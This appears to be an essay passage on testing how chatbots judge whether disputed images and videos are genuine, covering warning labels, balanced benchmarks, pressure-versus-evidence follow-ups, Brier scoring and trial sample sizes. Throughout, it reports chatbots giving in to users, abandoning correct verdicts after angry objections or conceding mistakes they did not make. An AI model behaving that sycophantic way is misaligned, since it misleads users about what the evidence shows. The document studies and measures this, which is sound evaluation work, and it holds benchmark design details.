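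Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to the chatbot's credibility. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that self-correction left Drew with higher ratings than the alternatives did. People rated Drew only at the end, and every group received a correction, so we can't tell whether trust rose or fell. The sample was also small; the statistics imply that the analysis included only 102 people. And Drew raised the error unprompted, after friendly small talk, which is very different from admitting a mistake to someone who has been arguing about a war photograph.

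A chatbot that has misjudged a picture has good reason to correct itself in the thread where it made the mistake. It should state the old verdict, the new one and the evidence for the change, so that people who shared the first answer can see what was wrong with it. If the user found the evidence, the chatbot should say so.

People trusted Drew, but if they admire a chatbot for admitting mistakes, they may admire it just as much for conceding one it did not make. A developer who judged a chatbot by users' trust after a dispute could end up rewarding sycophantic concessions.

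Warning users about sycophancy does not reliably protect them from it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label above the chat, and a second saw only that the chatbot was an AI. A third read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

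The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or whether they intended to repair the relationship. The label that mentioned only AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

The experiment does not rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and the data are compatible with either explicit warning reducing people's belief that they were in the right by up to about 0.2. A label might also work better in a dispute about a photograph, because the user can check the chatbot's agreement against outside evidence, whereas the chats in the experiment contained only one side of a personal conflict. But many people ask about a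 picture because they already suspect the answer, and a general warning does not tell them whether the chatbot agreed because of the evidence or because they insisted.

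## Testing whether a system does this well

User ratings can't show whether a chatbot handles disputed images or video well, because people may also like a chatbot that gives in to them. Developers need one test that compares the chatbot's verdicts with the truth, and a separate trial that measures how those verdicts affect people's beliefs.

### Choosing the images

Most journalists' tests have used only genuine or only fake material. The Tow Center test that CJR described used only genuine photographs, and NewsGuard's Sora test used only fake videos, so a program could judge authenticity perfectly in either test by always giving the same answer. Some models come close to doing that. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-11B-V flagged 86% of their fakes but also 80% of their genuine images, so its flag is only weak evidence that an image is fake (a likelihood ratio of 1.1).

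A test drawn from fact-checkers' archives would be lopsided too. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 25,000 claims, many with images or video, from the work of 104 fact-checking organisations. Only about 0.3% of the published fact-checks had found a claim acceptable as presented, so the researchers balanced the set. Without web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average squared error of 0.05 on the false or misleading claims and 1.21 on the acceptable ones, where 0 is perfect and 4 is the worst possible. Its overall error was 0.64, but on the archive's natural mix it would have been a nearly perfect 0.05 or so.

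Rothermel and colleagues balanced their dataset by having AI models rewrite false claims as true ones while keeping the pictures. Rewriting can correct a false caption, but it can't make an AI-generated picture genuine, so genuine pictures have to come from elsewhere, such as the credited press photographs that Yu and colleagues collected. The genuine pictures should include some that people have wrongly called fake, such as the photograph of the graves in Minab, because those are the ones users will dispute.

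A balanced test set could contain 200 images of each of six kinds. If a chatbot wrongly rejected 10 of 200 genuine photographs, its true error rate for such photographs would probably lie between 3% and 9%.

| Kind of image | Did AI or an editor make or change it? | Is the caption true? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No | Yes |
| AI-made | Yes | No |
| Edited | Yes | No |
| Miscaptioned | No | No |
| AI-enhanced | Yes | Yes, though some details may be invented |
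| Unsettled | The testers know, but the available evidence doesn't show it | The same |

Testers should score the two questions separately. Otherwise a chatbot that calls a miscaptioned photograph "AI-generated" would get credit for rejecting it.

Yu and colleagues excluded pictures of uncertain origin, so their benchmark can't show whether a model withholds a verdict when it should. Testers can create unsettled cases from pictures whose origin they know by removing the decisive evidence, such as the original file or an earlier copy, and blocking the model from finding it through web search. Independent judges should confirm that the remaining evidence isn't enough to decide whether the picture is genuine. A user in the test can later supply the missing evidence.

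The fakes should come from several companies' tools. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six models on AI-made faces from seven generators. On average, the models caught 80.6% of the faces from Flux.2 Pro but only 50.4% of those from Gemini 3. Using fakes from only one company's tools can also favour that company's chatbot. Gemini recognised Google's AI images in all five NewsGuard tests where the visible watermark had been removed, but it failed most of the prompts about OpenAI's Sora videos.

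The pictures should also be new, because models may have learned the answers to old disputes in training. Rothermel and colleagues found that, without search, models' average error rose from roughly 0.6 to more than 0.8 on claims that appeared after their training data ended.

Testers can find out why a chatbot fails by running each case three times, as *RW-Post* (2026) does for posts that combine text and images. The chatbot gets the post alone, then the post with the relevant evidence, then the post with access to the open web. If it succeeds with supplied evidence but fails on the open web, it has trouble finding evidence rather than weighing it.

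Companies objected to Full Fact's use of developer interfaces in its trial, but the charity couldn't tell which version of a chatbot people were getting in an app. In *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, The Decoder could only presume which models NewsGuard had tested. It is safest to test both the consumer product and a named version through the developer interface, and to upload the picture instead of a link.

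### Objections from both sides

After the chatbot gives its first verdict, the testers continue the conversation in five separate ways. In one, the user neutrally asks for a final answer. In the other four, the user insists that the picture is fake or that it is genuine, with or without evidence. Decisive evidence normally exists only for the true side, so the evidence for the false side is something worthless, such as a meaningless heatmap. With 1,200 images, this makes 6,000 conversations.

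Testers need the neutral message because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. If a chatbot abandons 12% of its correct verdicts after an angry message and 5% after a neutral one, the anger accounts for only about 7 percentage points.

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) used a similar design with 36 text-only scenarios. It varied evidence and pressure independently and compared each with a matched control. Some instructions meant to make models resist pressure made them move away from the user's view. A chatbot that grows more certain a photograph is genuine whenever someone angrily calls it fake is also responding to pressure. If a chatbot's confidence moves 10 points towards the user's view in half of the conversations and 10 points away in the other half, its average movement is zero. Testers should therefore also report the average size of the movement, whatever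 its direction.

The timing of worthless evidence also matters. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study of medical conversations in which fabricated sources made models more sycophantic when they came with the question, but less so once the model had answered. Some users in the test should therefore post their heatmap in the first message.

### Measuring verdicts and changes of verdict

| Measure | How to calculate it |
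|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection | Share of genuine images that the chatbot calls fake |
| Wrongful acceptance | Share of fake or miscaptioned images that it accepts |
| Right-to-wrong rate | Share of its right verdicts that become wrong after an objection without evidence |
| Wrong-to-right rate | Share of its wrong verdicts that become right after good evidence |
| Abstention | Share of unsettled images it calls "not established", and the same share for images that the evidence does settle |
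| Brier score | Average squared gap between its stated probability and the truth |

A chatbot could score perfectly on either of the two rates of change without weighing any evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, by Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), reports both rates for four small open models answering text questions. The table compares two of these models with two imaginary systems.

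| System | Right-to-wrong rate (lower is better) | Wrong-to-right rate (higher is better) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always gives in | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 61% | −10 |

The stubborn system passes the first half of the test and fails the second, while the compliant one does the reverse. Subtracting the rate at which a system changes its answer in the first half from the rate in the second gives both a score of zero. Most sycophancy benchmarks measure only the first half. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), for example, challenged 11 models only on image questions that all 11 had answered correctly.

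Measuring only how often a chatbot abandons right answers, or only how often it corrects wrong ones, can make a harmful change look like progress. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure, the rate at which it abandoned right answers on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell by 54. Training for both goals at once helped, but each of the four models still failed to improve on both goals together in at least one of the four sets of questions.

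Chatbots' willingness to correct themselves also depends on who supplies the evidence. When Ma and colleagues presented the same note as the user's opinion instead of a reference note, the share of mistakes corrected fell by 7 to 15 points across all four models. Some extra caution is reasonable, since a user can make things up. But in disputes over pictures the evidence usually comes from a user, so testers should present it as coming from one and let the chatbot check it.

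Testers should also count two kinds of change that these rates don't include. A chatbot may change a right verdict to "it's hard to say" because the user is angry. It may also correct a wrong verdict after an objection that contains no evidence, which improves its accuracy only by luck, since giving in would have led to a wrong verdict if the user had been wrong. Where a model's reasoning is visible, testers can use a criterion from Islam and colleagues, who count a reversal as sycophantic if the model had reached the right answer and then adopted the user's wrong one without citing new visual evidence.

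### A Brier score for five verdicts

To calculate a Brier score, testers write 1 for a fake picture and 0 for a genuine one, subtract that number from the chatbot's probability that the picture is fake, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares over all pictures, and a lower score is better.

| Picture | Probability of a fake | Truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made explosion | 95% | 1 | 0.0025 |
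| Agency photograph | 10% | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Edited photograph of a crowd | 60% | 1 | 0.1600 |
| Anonymous witness's photograph | 40% | 0 | 0.1600 |
| Genuine photograph of graves | 90% | 0 | 0.8100 |

The errors add up to 1.1425, so the score is 0.23. A chatbot that answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse, even though this chatbot leaned the right way on four of the five pictures. The confident mistake about the graves accounts for 71% of the total error. If the chatbot had put that picture at 60%, it would still have been wrong, but its score would have been 0.14.

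Testers can recalculate the score after each kind of objection. The score should hardly change after an empty objection and should improve after one that offers good evidence. Testers can also use the score for pictures the chatbot can't settle, because they know whether those pictures are genuine.

### A fair trial of AI and human correctors

Testers should measure a chatbot's accuracy thoroughly before trying it on people, because a small check can mislead. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study by Rani's team, the chatbot passed an early check on eight items but misjudged some of the pairs selected for the study.

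In a fair comparison, an AI and an experienced fact-checker each write a correction for every image, using the same file of evidence, at the same length and with the same verdict. Fixing the verdict avoids the problem in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, where the AI's corrections were also less accurate than the human ones.

The trial then varies the actual author and the source label separately. Half of the people who read the AI's text are told that an AI wrote it, and the other half are told that a fact-checker did. The fact-checker's text gets the same two labels, and a fifth group sees no correction. Researchers can compare the two texts under the same label to see who writes better corrections, and compare the two labels on the same text to measure the label's effect. They would have to tell participants about the false labels afterwards.

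Half the images should be genuine and half fake, with strong evidence for some images in each group and weak evidence for others. Participants estimate the chance that each image is fake before and after reading the correction. Four weeks later, they judge the same images again, along with new ones. Live conversation needs a separate trial, because the speed and length of the AI's replies are then part of what it offers.

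### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the effect, *d*, measured in standard deviations:

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d²

The value 1.960 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.842 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Jaidka and colleagues found an effect of *d* = 0.097 for their chatbot. For an effect that small, *n* is about 1,670 in each group, so five groups would need about 8,350 people. Nahar and colleagues planned their labelling experiment for a larger effect and had roughly 100 people per group. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of two groups would detect an effect of 0.097 only about one time in ten.

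Even 1,670 people per group may be too few. Jaidka's figure of 0.097 compares a chatbot's correction with no correction at all, and the difference between two good corrections could easily be smaller. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people, or about 6,670 per group. Testing whether the label matters more for the AI's text than for the human's would take about 3,340 per group, if that difference were also 0.097. Only about half of Jaidka's participants returned after a week, so a trial with a later retest should recruit at least twice as many people as it needs at the end.

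If people's scores before and after the correction have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier score reduces the number of participants needed from 1,670 to about 1,070. More participants can't make up for too few images, because a result from eight pictures may not hold for others.

### Why a fall in belief is a bad measure

Many studies of corrections report only how far belief in false claims fell. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure can make a harmful correction look effective, because people may have become more suspicious of everything.

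Suppose one chatbot lowers belief in both fake and genuine pictures by 15 points, while another lowers belief in fakes by 10 points and raises belief in genuine pictures by 5. The second improves discernment by 15 points. The first does not improve it at all, although it scores better on a test that measures only the fall in belief in fakes. If nine in ten of the pictures people see are genuine, the first moves their beliefs an average of 12 points away from the truth, and the second moves them 5.5 points towards it.

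Guay and colleagues recommend reporting discernment as the main result, followed by the separate effects on true and false items, since discernment can improve because people believe more genuine pictures or because they believe fewer fakes. They also advise researchers to decide in advance how much each kind of error matters. The Brier score is also useful for pictures with weak evidence, because it penalises a correction that leaves people too certain.

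### Benchmarks under way

Full Fact is developing its own benchmark. It argues that no independent, public-interest mechanism systematically checks whether AI services give accurate, transparent, timely and consistent information. In its trial, Full Fact asked each question both before and after publishing a fact-check, a method worth keeping.

Rothermel and colleagues plan to add new claims to their benchmark every quarter until at least the end of 2028, and Yu and colleagues also designed their collection of circulating fakes to keep growing. Rothermel and colleagues score authenticity, context and truth separately and let models express uncertainty. In their test on claims from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 with web search did best, with an average squared error of 0.18. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, so dividing by four gives a rough Brier equivalent of 0.05. No model got down to 0.1 on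 their own scale, which they consider a reasonable standard for acceptable fact-checking, though newer models have since come out.

No published benchmark appears to test a chatbot's verdicts on whether images are authentic when users dispute those verdicts. Existing image benchmarks don't include user objections, and the ones that measure how chatbots respond to both pressure and evidence don't use images. A developer could combine the two approaches by adding the five follow-up messages to the images that Yu and colleagues collected, but would still need to find images with false captions and images whose authenticity is unsettled.
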